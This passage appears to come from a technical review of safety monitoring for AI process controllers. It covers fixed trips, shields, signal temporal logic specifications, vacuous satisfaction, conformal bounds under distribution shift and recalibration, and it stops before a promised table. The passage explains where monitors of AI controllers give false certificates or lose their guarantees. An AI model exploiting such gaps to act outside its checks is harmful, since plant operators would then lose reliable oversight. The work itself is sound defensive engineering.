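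The operating record is impressive for production but weak as evidence of safety. If a controller runs for 840 hours without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 280 hours at 95% confidence. After four years without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.75 dangerous failures a year, still more than seven times the rate in the reactor calculation. Showing from experience alone that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure. The companies were therefore right to rely on other equipment for safety. Their accounts don't report how often the rule-based limits restricted the AI, which would help show how much it depends on them.

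In another example, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the AI system chose new settings in the cloud, and the local control system checked them against limits set by the operators before applying them. The AI system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. As at Yokkaichi, the AI optimised energy use while simpler software restricted its actions. Checking each command against fixed limits is a basic form of shielding, but it doesn't evaluate a requirement over a whole trajectory.

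### What fixed trips miss

One weakness of independent protection is that a fixed trip does not account for how the plant's state will change. With the slow cooling described earlier, the reactor's trip has to act at 96 °C, so it would have stopped the original run, which peaked at 97 °C and satisfied its specification. The predictive monitor had certified at minute 2 that this run would stay within the temperature limit.

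However, the monitor must not be able to cancel the trip, because its certificate holds with only 95% probability, while a SIL 2 function may fail in at most 1% of demands. Engineers can use the forecast to reduce the heating earlier and keep the reactor below 96 °C. If the reactor still reaches that temperature, they can let the trip act regardless of the forecast.

An unnecessary trip also stops production, and restarting a plant can be dangerous. For robots, Huang and colleagues argue that protection based only on distance causes needless stops, because ordinary sensors can't distinguish a trained operator from an intruder. A predictive monitor won't necessarily reduce the number of stops, though. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators.

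Tight limits can also remove the reason for using AI. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on an AI component's output can restrict it so much that it merely imitates the limiter. Limits that depend only on the current input are usually unsuitable for a physical plant because the plant takes time to respond.

Trips can express some requirements over time. A safety controller has timers, so it can check whether a relief valve opened within two seconds of an alarm. Selyunin and colleagues showed that hardware can also check more complicated requirements, by rewriting formulas to refer only to the past. But every additional condition makes the logic harder to review and test, so engineers may prefer to keep a long specification, such as one for a complete batch, in a separate monitor without safety credit.

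Such a monitor can still make the plant safer by reducing demands on the protection system. If the AI controller would trigger the reactor's trip five times a year and the monitor prevented four of those trips, one would remain. Engineers can confirm this improvement by counting the trips, without having to trust the monitor's forecasts.

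## Whether the specification captures safety

A monitor can reduce demands on the protection system only for the dangers that its specification describes. Suppose the reactor's specification limits the temperature to 100 °C but contains nothing about pressure. At 90 °C, a side reaction starts to produce gas, and the vessel bursts. The online monitor shows a margin of 10 °C until the accident, and a proof that the temperature never passes 100 °C is still correct. A shield could make things worse by replacing a harmless action with one that keeps the reactor cooler but closes the gas vent.

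Anomaly detectors and independent protection depend less on the formula. A detector that reads the pressure can flag a rise, and a relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the cause. But engineers must first decide that the vessel needs a relief valve. If they base both the formulas and the protection system on the same list of hazards, both can fail to cover a hazard missing from that list, even though the equipment is separate.

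### Finding the requirements

Maler helped create STL, but in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* he is sceptical about complete specifications. He considers them realistic for something like a chip that implements a hardware protocol. He argues that physical systems typically have no comprehensive list of requirements that holds in every state, and that airplanes fly without one. He would rather use formulas to describe patterns that trigger a response, which don't have to be the exact opposite of a requirement. For example, a monitor can raise a flag when a value approaches its limit or when a request has used most of the time allowed for it.

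Such a monitor is useful even if its list of dangers is incomplete, but a positive robustness value then means only that none of the listed dangers occurred. Operators shouldn't take it to mean that the plant is safe.

Process engineers usually look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant one section at a time and combines each quantity with guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse". "More pressure" would have led the reactor team to ask what could raise the pressure. For each dangerous deviation, the team can write a formula or record which other protection covers it. A HAZOP is a better starting point than the list of available signals because it begins with how people could get hurt, but the result still depends on how well the team knows the chemistry.

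A team that knows which behaviour is dangerous may still have trouble writing it down. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues sort requirements into limits on a signal's value, shapes such as spikes and oscillations, and relationships between signals, including how far a value overshoots a new target. STL can't express some of these, including many oscillation requirements, because a formula can't refer back to the value a signal had when some condition became true. This matters for AI controllers because a policy that keeps driving a valve back and forth can wear it out while the temperature stays within its limits. Signal first-order logic, a more expressive language, covers every type in the taxonomy.

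Boufaied and colleagues classified the requirements of an aerospace system. Every requirement fitted their taxonomy, and the right type was obvious in the vast majority of cases. This is good evidence that the types cover what engineers already write, but classifying written requirements can't reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down. They also deliberately left out requirements on frequencies, which a plant with compressors or turbines may need for vibration.

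### Requirements that hold because nothing happened

Suppose a specification requires the relief valve to open within two seconds whenever the pressure exceeds 8 bar. If the pressure never exceeds 5 bar, the run satisfies this requirement whatever the valve does, which is called vacuous satisfaction. Robustness does not reveal this, because "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". The run therefore has a robustness of at least 3, the gap between 5 and 8 bar, even if the valve is stuck shut.

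If the pressure stays below 8 bar during operation, the danger never arises, but the run is not evidence that the valve works. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a check for such runs. For each conditional requirement, their program writes a second formula stating that the trigger never occurs during the period in which it matters. If a run satisfies this formula, the program reports the run as vacuous. The check is particularly useful in falsification, where a search that finds no violation means little if most of its simulations never reached 8 bar.

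Some formulas hold in every possible run. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed v will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

F[0,30]((v > 100) → G[0,20](v > 100)).

No car can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the condition before the arrow is false at that moment, so the implication is true then. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at time 0. A parked car therefore satisfies the formula, with a robustness of 100. Replacing the arrow with "and" gives the intended meaning, and the parked car then has a robustness of −100.

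The same team tested their debugging program on 87 formulas from an earlier study, in which 20 university participants with little experience of requirements and ten people from industry used a graphical tool to formalise requirements for a car. Five formulas were always true or always false, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that made no difference to the result. In total, 22% had a flaw that a program could find without any information about the car. The other 68 formulas could still be wrong, since a speed limit of 180 instead of 100 would pass every check. The slowest formula took 11 hours to check, which is acceptable for work done before operation.

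### Comparing degrees with bars

When a specification joins a temperature limit and a pressure limit with "and", its robustness is the smaller of the two margins, even though one is in degrees and the other in bars. If the reactor is 3 °C below its temperature limit and 0.5 bar below its pressure limit, the robustness is 0.5 and comes from the pressure. If the engineers record pressure in kilopascals instead, the same pressure margin is 50, so the robustness is 3 and comes from the temperature. Changing the units doesn't change the sign of the robustness, so the verdict is right in both cases.

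The size of the robustness value matters when a filter uses it to choose an action. If action A would leave margins of 2 °C and 3 bar, and action B would leave 10 °C and 1.5 bar, a filter that maximises robustness chooses A because its smallest margin is 2, compared with 1.5 for B. With pressure in kilopascals, the margins are 2 and 300 for A and 10 and 150 for B, so the same filter chooses B even though the plant has not changed.

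Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* that the size of robustness depends on the units of measurement. Their error score stays the same when the whole robustness value is multiplied by a positive number. This solves the problem for a formula with one unit, but not for a formula that mixes pressure with other quantities, because changing only the pressure unit doesn't multiply the whole value by a single number.

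A simple remedy is to divide each margin by the distance between the normal value and the limit. If the reactor normally runs at 90 °C and 6 bar, with limits of 100 °C and 10 bar, action A's smallest remaining margin is 20%, for temperature, and action B's is 38%, for pressure. The filter then chooses B whatever the units. Engineers still have to decide whether having 20% of the temperature margin left is as serious as having 20% of the pressure margin left. For a monitor that doesn't choose actions, it is simpler to show the two margins separately.

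### How long a limit was exceeded

The robustness of an "always" requirement is the minimum margin over time, so it depends only on the worst moment. Suppose a reactor seal can withstand temperatures above 95 °C for at most two minutes in any hour. In one run, the temperature is 97 °C for one minute. In another, it is 97 °C for half an hour, and the seal fails. The requirement "always T ≤ 95" has a robustness of −2 in both runs.

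Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator for such cases. It requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window, in one stretch or several. For the seal, T ≤ 95 must hold for at least 58 minutes in every hour. The first run satisfies this and the second doesn't. The team also define a robustness value for the operator, prove that it agrees with the verdict, and show how to compute it online.

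Their main example comes from IEEE 1547, a standard for connecting generators such as solar installations to the grid. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total and 1.3 times the peak for at most 16 milliseconds in total, and it may never exceed twice the peak. An ordinary "always" requirement with a limit of 1.3 times the peak would forbid harmless spikes, while a limit of twice the peak would allow the voltage to stay at 1.9 times the peak for the whole minute.

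Chen and colleagues claim that STL can't express cumulative requirements. For sampled signals this isn't quite right, because a formula could list every permitted combination of readings and join them with "or". With one reading a minute, the seal would need 1,770 combinations. The voltage standard, sampled every 0.1 milliseconds, would need more than 10⁷⁹, so in practice the claim holds. Engineers who want to keep an existing STL tool can more easily calculate the number of minutes above 95 °C in the past hour as a new signal and require it never to exceed two.

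### Dangers that no sensor measures

The hottest point in a reactor may be deep inside, where there is no thermometer. When the wall is at 90 °C, the centre might be at 96 °C if the stirrer is at full speed and at 104 °C if it is slowing down. The specification should therefore constrain the centre temperature, but the monitor can't evaluate that requirement.

Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, learn a substitute that uses only available measurements. Applied to the reactor, their method would work like this:

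1. Engineers simulate many runs. The simulator knows the centre temperature, so a program can label each run as safe or unsafe.
2. The program keeps only what the plant's sensors would have recorded and removes the last few time steps, so that the learned formula has to predict the danger early.
3. A search tries different STL formulas over the remaining measurements, using simulated annealing, and looks for one that separates safe runs from unsafe ones. Engineers restrict the search to types of formula that make sense for their plant, and they can make a missed danger cost more than a false alarm.
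4. The program repeats the search and combines several of the resulting formulas into one monitor, using their robustness values.

The resulting monitor might be a formula that an engineer can question, such as "the wall stays below 88 °C whenever the stirrer runs below half speed", whereas an earlier method produced decision trees with hundreds of nodes. In two simulated driving studies, the new monitors outperformed existing approaches.

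The learned formula can't always be right, because the same measurements can come from a safe or an unsafe state. The method also assumes noise-free sensors and must start from the requirement on the centre temperature. It can therefore make a known hazard visible to the monitor, but it can't find one that is missing from the list or the simulator.

A program can also learn formulas when people can only say which runs were good. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (Chen, Giustini and colleagues, 2026) does this for wireless networks, using ratings of service quality as the labels. The program returns a set of formulas, and with high probability at least one of them reaches a chosen accuracy. Accuracy would be the wrong target for safety, because if one run in 100 is dangerous, a formula that every run satisfies is 99% accurate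 but never flags the dangerous run.

For some requirements, such as "the gripper isn't holding anything", the only measurement is a camera image, and there is no obvious inequality to check. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer supplies reference images of an empty gripper, and the condition holds while the current image's embedding is within a threshold distance of a reference image's embedding. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances at four moments are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the last exceeds the threshold, when the gripper takes hold of an object.

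The team set the thresholds with conformal prediction and report strong agreement with monitors that had access to the objects' true positions. They also warn that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinction the engineer intends. In a robot cell, an image of a person in grey overalls beside a grey machine might be very close to an image of the empty cell. A margin of 0.006 also has no physical meaning, so an engineer can't compare it with a sensor's accuracy, as they could with a margin in degrees. This logic seems suitable for checking whether a robot is doing its task, but a light curtain or laser scanner is better for detecting people.

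### When the specification describes the task

A dangerous run can satisfy a specification that researchers take from the task instead of a hazard analysis. In the experiments on MORTAR, the method that repairs a robot arm's actions, for example, Wang and colleagues define the safety requirement for each task as successfully completing it. For each formula, the last column of the table gives a dangerous run that would satisfy it.

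| Task | What the standard formula requires | A dangerous run that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach point | At some moment, the finger is within 0.24 of the target | The arm hits a person on the way |
| Stack cube | At some moment, the cube is within 0.024 of its place and not below it | The cube then falls onto someone's hand |
| Insert peg | From second 4 to second 5, the peg is within 0.12 of the hole | The arm forces the peg in and cracks the part |
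| Balance ball | From second 1 to second 5, the ball is within 0.25 of the tray's position | The tray swings into a bystander |
| Catch ball | At some moment, the ball is within 0.1 of the tool | The arm lunges at a dangerous speed |

None of the formulas limits force or speed or refers to people or obstacles. A robot that stops and stays stopped because someone has reached into its workspace violates the requirement to reach its target. MORTAR might even respond to the low predicted score by trying to move the arm again.

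The strict specifications have the same problem. For stacking, they reduce the permitted distance from 0.024 to 0.012, which makes the task harder without ruling out any of these dangers. The specification for balancing the ball comes closest to a safety property, since a heavy object that falls off a tray could injure someone.

A higher success rate in these tests is therefore not evidence of fewer hazardous events. Nobody knows whether the peg-insertion failures that the repairs prevented were dangerous, or whether the arm pushed harder in the additional successes. To find out, the team could record contact forces, speeds and collisions in the same simulated runs, with and without repairs.

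### How well people read and write the formulas

An engineer who reviews a specification has to judge whether it rules out everything dangerous. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this ability. They showed 62 people the starting position of a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification for one team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would keep the team out of danger and win the game. If not, they had to say whether the specification allowed a loss or was impossible to satisfy.

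Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

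People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak. Rewriting the formulas as indented English text or as decision trees made no significant difference. Plant engineers might do better, because they would know their reactor far better than these participants knew the game. Even so, a reviewer's signature is weak evidence that a specification is complete.

Writing formulas is also error-prone. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study, tested students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL without real-valued signals. According to Siu and colleagues, participants misunderstood "eventually" and "until" and sometimes left out an operator or added one by accident. They made many of these mistakes when translating English into formulas, and did better when translating formulas into English.

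LLMs could take over the translation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes them as the most common approach and says they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks. But *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns logics with simple true-or-false statements. In a plant, the translator also has to get the units and thresholds right. If a reactor must cool "within five minutes" and the tool counts in seconds, translating the limit as F[0,5] gives the reactor only five seconds. Error rates measured on the simpler logics don't include such mistakes.

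The tests can also be small. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compares six LLMs on 15 requirements ranging from easy to very hard. Even if a model translated all 15 correctly, its true error rate on similar requirements could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

Some translators sort each sentence into one of a fixed set of patterns and then fill in the signals and numbers. This seems to suit safety requirements better, because engineers can check each pattern once and then check only the values. Even a faithful translation will still lack anything the original sentence omitted.

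### Evidence that a specification is complete enough

Engineers can measure how often a specification misses hazards they learn about in other ways, although no test can show that it covers every hazard. To do this, they collect recordings of trips, operator takeovers, near misses and accidents at similar plants, and evaluate the specification's formulas on each one. Even if the formulas flag all 30 events in a sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate for such events is almost 10%. A single miss is more informative because it identifies a missing requirement.

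Falsification can also be used in reverse, to search for a run that satisfies every formula while some other quantity becomes as extreme as possible. If the reactor can reach 14 bar without violating its specification, but the vessel can withstand only 10 bar, the search has found a gap in the specification. The earlier simulation in which a filter let the output rise to 2.1, far outside its band, exposed such a gap by accident. The search can find only gaps that the simulator can represent, so the simulator should model more quantities than the specification covers.

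The reviewers need testing as well. Before a review, a colleague can plant ten errors in the specification, such as a wrong threshold or a deleted requirement. If the reviewers find six of the ten and three real errors, they have probably found about 60% of the real errors too, which suggests two more remain. The estimate is rough, especially if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, but it is more informative than the reviewers' confidence.

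Once the plant is running, engineers should investigate every trip or takeover that no formula flagged. How many unflagged events they can accept depends on what the specification is for. A monitor that covers four of the five causes of trips is useful if the protection system stays in place. If a company wanted to rely on the monitor instead of a relief valve, the specification would have to cover every cause of high pressure, including those nobody has seen yet.

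## Whether the guarantees hold on the real plant

Even if the specification covers every hazard, a guarantee holds only while the plant matches the assumptions behind it. A proof applies to the equations that model the plant, and a conformal bound applies to the distribution that produced the calibration set. The real plant can depart from both when its cooling pipes foul or a supplier changes the feedstock, and the simulator may have been wrong from the start. The online monitor and the high-temperature trip avoid this problem because they evaluate the measured temperature, but they don't forecast it.

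### What a change does to a proof and to a conformal bound

The controller verified earlier removes half of the reactor's deviation from 90 °C every minute, and a barrier certificate proved that the temperature stays between 85 and 95 °C. Suppose a new feedstock releases extra heat that adds d degrees a minute. A deviation of x then becomes 0.5x + d after one minute. At the upper edge of the certified range, x is 5 and the next deviation is 2.5 + d, so the certificate still holds if d is at most 2.5. If d is 6, a reactor that starts at 90 °C reaches 96, 99 and 100.5 °C over the next three minutes. The proof is still valid for the equation it used, but that equation leaves out the extra heat.

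Engineers can include a disturbance of up to 2.5 °C a minute in the original proof. During operation, they can compare each measured temperature change with the one the equation predicts. If the two differ by more than 2.5 °C a minute, the proof no longer applies. In the example, this check would raise an alarm at 96 °C, two minutes before the reactor passes its limit.

A conformal bound loses its coverage more gradually. Suppose the margin C is 2 °C, and fouling makes every forecast 1 °C more optimistic than it was during calibration. A bound is now wrong whenever the score without fouling would have been above 1 °C. If 15 of the 99 calibration scores were above 1 °C, about 15% of the bounds will be wrong instead of 5%, but the monitor will still report them as 95% bounds. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes the same problem in driving, where changes in traffic density or road visibility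 can invalidate a guarantee obtained from earlier data.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and plant

Engineers choosing the disturbance for a proof need to know how far the equation can be from the plant. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound on this difference for every state and action, and the bound holds with a stated probability. If the bound were 2 °C a minute for the reactor, it would be within the certificate's tolerance of 2.5 °C. However, the bound applies to the average next state, so random variation around that average would have to stay within the remaining 0.5 °C.

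A small measured gap is convincing only to the extent that the system used for comparison resembles the real plant. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) compares a simple model with a detailed simulator, such as Gazebo or PyBullet, that stands in for the real system. If neither includes fouled pipes, the measured gap won't reflect the effects of fouling. *SPiDR* (2025) derives a bound from the spread of simulated next states, which is useful where engineers know which quantities are uncertain. But if every version of the simulator assumes clean pipes, the versions can agree closely and all be wrong. None of these works reports the gap for an operating process plant.

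### Robust conformal prediction

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) enlarges the conformal margin to allow for a limited distribution shift. The method assumes that the distance between the calibration and operating distributions is at most ε. This distance can be total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. In that case, if ε is 0.03, an event with a probability of 98% during calibration has a probability of at least 95% in operation, so engineers who want 95% in operation have to calibrate for 98%.

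With K calibration trajectories and an accepted failure probability δ, the quantile level becomes

(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε).

Multiplying by K and rounding up gives the rank of the score to use as the margin. The table shows the ranks for K = 99 and δ = 0.05.

| Shift ε | Required rank among 99 scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 |
| 0.03 | 98 |
| 0.04 | 99, the largest score |
| 0.05 | 100, so no finite margin exists |

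More data help only while the shift ε is smaller than δ. A finite margin needs at least (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε) trajectories, rounded up. With δ = 0.05, this is 49 trajectories for a shift of 0.03 and 999 for a shift of 0.049. Once the shift reaches 0.05, no number of trajectories is enough, because 5% of the operating runs could be of a kind that never occurred during calibration, and their errors could have any size.

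The original indirect method divides δ by the number of forecast steps, so a 200-step forecast with δ = 0.05 would require a shift below 0.00025. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, and use the largest of these scaled errors as the run's score. With one score per run, δ doesn't have to be divided, so the shift only has to stay below δ.

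### How large a small change can be

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, each with a deliberate change between the calibration and test runs. They accepted a failure probability of 0.2 in the experiments listed here.

| System | Change after calibration | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of an F-16 | Standard deviation of the noise rises from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.142 |
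| Robot arm that moves a box | Range of starting positions moves by 1 cm in two directions | 0.051 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | Reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 |
| Whole swarm of 5, 7 or 10 drones | Reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 0.140, 0.077 or 0.145 |

In the F-16 experiment, the aircraft had to stay at or above 60 feet. The team added noise to one simulated flight, and the predictor forecast the last five time steps from the earlier ones. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, the shift of 0.142 raises the required rank from 1,601 to 1,885. When the team calibrated the formula's robustness directly, only the enlarged margin achieved the intended 80% coverage over 50 repetitions with 100 test trajectories each.

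The drones had to avoid the ground and 14 obstacles and then reach a goal. For a single drone, the coverage of the enlarged margin centred above 80%. Zhao and colleagues also required the swarm of five to maintain a communication link, and they report that the ordinary margin fell short of its target for the swarm. The version that calibrates individual forecasts exceeded 80% in both cases but gave lower robustness bounds.

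These results support the theorem, but every estimated shift in the table is larger than 0.05, so none of these systems would have had a finite margin at the 95% level. The shifts were this large even though the drones' speed had changed by less than 2% and the robot's boxes by a centimetre. The robot test was also easier than real operation because the team left out runs in which the robot failed to complete the placement.

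### How engineers could know ε

Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by comparing scores from calibration runs with scores from 500 to 1,000 runs made after the change. This is a sensible way to test a theorem, and they describe ε as a tuning parameter in practice. But a plant with 500 recordings from the new conditions could calibrate on them and would no longer need the correction for that change. Robust conformal prediction is most useful when such recordings don't exist, which is also when ε is hardest to estimate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) concludes that the difficulty of evaluating distances between distributions has held back the use of conformal methods under distribution shift.

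Plant records can sometimes be used to bound ε. If at most three batches in 100 use an unfamiliar feedstock, and the others behave as they did during calibration, ε is at most 0.03 whatever happens in those three. This argument doesn't work for ageing, which affects every batch. Total variation also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. After a cleaning, the forecasts might all become too pessimistic, which makes the bounds safer but can still produce a large ε.

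If engineers know how the mix of operating conditions has changed, they can reweight the calibration runs. Suppose 75% of the calibration runs used feedstock A and 25% used B, and the plant now uses equal amounts of each. Each A run should then count two-thirds as much as before, and each B run twice as much. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights from a limited set of operating trajectories, for a method that learns STL formulas. Reweighting assumes that the plant still responds to A and B as it did before, and it can't help with a feedstock that no calibration run used.

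Engineers can also check each bound directly by comparing it with the true robustness after the run. If more than 5% of the bounds were wrong, the chance of getting 59 correct ones in a row would be below 5%. For a reactor that makes one batch a day, collecting this evidence would take two months after each change. During that time, it seems wise to rely on the trip and treat the forecasts as advice.

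### An average guarantee in a dangerous state

Even without a distribution shift, the guaranteed error rate is an average over runs and may not hold for the reactor's current state. Suppose 90% of runs start at a normal temperature, and the monitor's bound is wrong in 1% of them. The other 10% start hot, and the bound is wrong in 41% of those. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, which matches the guaranteed rate, but an operator whose reactor starts hot faces a 41% chance that the bound is wrong.

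A monitor can meet its coverage target on real data and still miss many violations. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recorded road traffic from Waymo. A neural network estimated the robustness of various requirements from overhead images rendered from the recordings. The observed coverage of the bounds stayed above the 90% target. One safety-critical requirement was satisfied 96% of the time, and 98.5% of the certificates for it were correct. But the monitor also certified the requirement as satisfied at about 32% of the moments when it was violated, which hardly affected the average because violations were so rare.

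Engineers could calibrate hot starts separately to give them their own guarantee. At δ = 0.05, this requires at least 19 hot-start runs, so if one run in ten starts hot, the engineers have to record about 190 runs in total. They can't divide the data much further, because an exact combination of temperature, pressure and flow may never occur twice.

Zhao and colleagues suggest a margin that varies with the situation. A second model estimates the likely size of the forecast error, and the engineers calibrate the ratio of the actual error to this estimate. If the calibrated ratio is 2, an expected error of 0.5 °C gives a margin of 1 °C, and an expected error of 3 °C gives a margin of 6 °C. This should make the bounds more useful in difficult states, but the guarantee still holds only on average over runs.

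### Checking every minute of the day

A monitor that issues a new 95% bound every minute makes 1,440 checks a day, and an average of 72 of them could be wrong. The errors may cluster in a few bad days or occur every day, so the guarantee for a single check doesn't usefully bound the probability that all 1,440 are right. Dividing the allowed error probability δ by 1,440 would restore a 95% guarantee for the day but would require 28,799 calibration days, or about 79 years.

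Using the largest error in each calibration day as that day's score takes much less calibration data. With only 19 calibration days, the resulting margin covers every check in a new day with 95% probability. But the margin is large, because the worst error of a day is usually far bigger than a typical one. To measure this effect, Hoxha and colleagues calibrated the same monitor in two ways, once for a guarantee at a single random time in an episode and once for a guarantee at all times in the episode. Both guarantees had a target of 90%. The requirements in the table had to hold over the current and previous four time steps.

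| Requirement | Margin, random time | Moments certified | Margin, whole episode | Moments certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossroad, clear ahead | 0.39 | 96.7% | 5.82 | 49.8% |
| Waymo, clear ahead | 0.82 | 96.9% | 6.36 | 64.1% |
| Waymo, the safety-critical requirement above | 2.11 | 85.0% | 6.02 | 52.0% |

The road ahead was clear at almost every moment in the first two rows, so the stronger guarantee left between a third and half of the safe moments without a certificate. In the last row, the stronger guarantee eliminated the wrong certificates. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a monitor that only advises an operator. It would be a poor basis for automatic action, because a reactor's bounds could be wrong in the 72 most dangerous minutes of every day and still satisfy a 95% guarantee for a random minute.

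### When the specification changes

A plant's specifications change too, for example when a new product needs a lower temperature limit. If the controller keeps acting as before, a new limit doesn't change the distribution of trajectories, so engineers should be able to reuse their calibration runs. Hoxha and colleagues designed their monitor for this purpose.

The network estimates the robustness of 70 simple statements. Each applies "always" or "eventually" to one of seven quantities, such as the clearance ahead, over one of five time windows. Computing the robustness of a formula that joins these statements with "and" and "or" takes only minimums and maximums, which can't fall when their inputs rise. Lower bounds for the statements therefore give a lower bound for the formula. One calibration gives a single margin that holds for every formula in this family at once.

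A second version estimates only the seven current values and stores them, so it handles a wider range of formulas. At the simulated crossroad, it was more precise than the first version for short windows, but its errors accumulated over longer ones. For a window reaching back 16 steps, its margin was 2.25, compared with 0.56 for the first version.

The margins in the table are smaller than the shared margin because the team recalculated them for each formula from the stored errors. Each is valid if its formula was chosen in advance. If engineers try many formulas and keep the one that receives a certificate, they need the shared margin. They also need new recordings if the AI controller reacts to the new limit, because its trajectories will then change.

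### Corrections that invalidate the margin

A monitor that can override the controller changes the data its margin depends on. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), for example, triggers a safety override when the worst-case predicted robustness is negative. Suppose the reactor's AI controller never opened the cooling valve beyond 30% in the calibration runs. If the monitor then opens it fully, the reactor enters a situation those runs didn't cover, so they can't show whether the forecast errors there stay within the margin.

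*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls a distribution shift endogenous when a change in the controller itself causes it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. The car calculates its safety distance from how far pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths. Using that distance changes how the car drives, pedestrians react to the change, and the distance may no longer be right.

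The guarantee can fail completely. In an example in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), a state x must stay at or above zero. In the model, x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so a positive input lowers x instead of raising it. The calibration controller always applies a negative input, which raises x, so every calibration run is safe.

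With an input of −1, runs lasting one time unit and a target of 90%, the conformal margin for the model error is about 6.2. A control barrier function with this margin and a decay rate of 1 requires an input of at least 5.2 for any x between 0 and 1, because the plant model predicts that a positive input raises x. The larger input doubles the model error to more than 12, and every run from this range falls below zero within 0.13 time units. A plant model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale whenever a filter uses stronger actions than the calibration runs contained.

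### Recalibrating after each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues respond by changing the controller in small steps. They begin with a margin large enough to be safe, run the controller, and calibrate a new margin on the resulting trajectories. Before each update, they calculate how much it could change the trajectories and add that amount to the margin. Suppose the reactor's measured margin is 2 °C, and each percentage-point change in valve position can increase the forecast error by at most 0.1 °C. An update that moves the valve by up to five points then needs a margin of 2.5 °C.

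The 2025 method gives a guarantee after every update. An alternative is to keep recalibrating until the margin stops changing, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one such method has been proved to converge under certain conditions, but not to provide coverage after each update. However, the 2025 method's calculation depends on how strongly the plant can react to a change in the controller. Engineers have to estimate this from plant knowledge or experiments, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails.

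The 2025 guarantee needs more data because it also limits the chance of an unrepresentative calibration set. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence in the calibration set, the paper's formula requires at least 600 runs after each update. A tighter calculation with the binomial distribution would require only 59. At one batch a day, 59 runs take about two months, so an AI controller that developers update every month would never finish its calibration.

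Adaptive calibration instead adjusts the margin after every run. In a simple version for the reactor, the monitor raises the margin by 0.95 °C after each wrong bound and lowers it by 0.05 °C after each correct one. If the margin starts at 2 °C and never exceeds 12 °C, at most 60 bounds can be wrong over 1,000 runs, because each wrong bound beyond the expected 50 would leave the margin 1 °C higher. The argument does not depend on the distribution, so it also covers ageing and new feedstocks.

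But this only limits the average over a long period, and the margin widens only after the monitor has made errors. If the margin is 2 °C when the feedstock changes, the next ten bounds could all be wrong. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* points out the same limit for AdaptNC, a method that adapts both the score and the margin, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write that adaptive methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for control. Also, if a filter stops a run that the monitor expected to overheat, nobody learns whether the reactor would have overheated. The monitor should therefore forecast the plant with its filter active, so that engineers can compare the forecast with what happened.

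Adaptive calibration is a good way to keep an advisory monitor useful as the plant ages. For automatic corrections, recalibrating after each update gives better evidence if the plant can supply the runs.

### The data needed for rare failures

The table shows the smallest calibration sets that give a finite margin, first without a distribution shift and then with a shift of half the accepted failure probability. The times are based on one batch a day.

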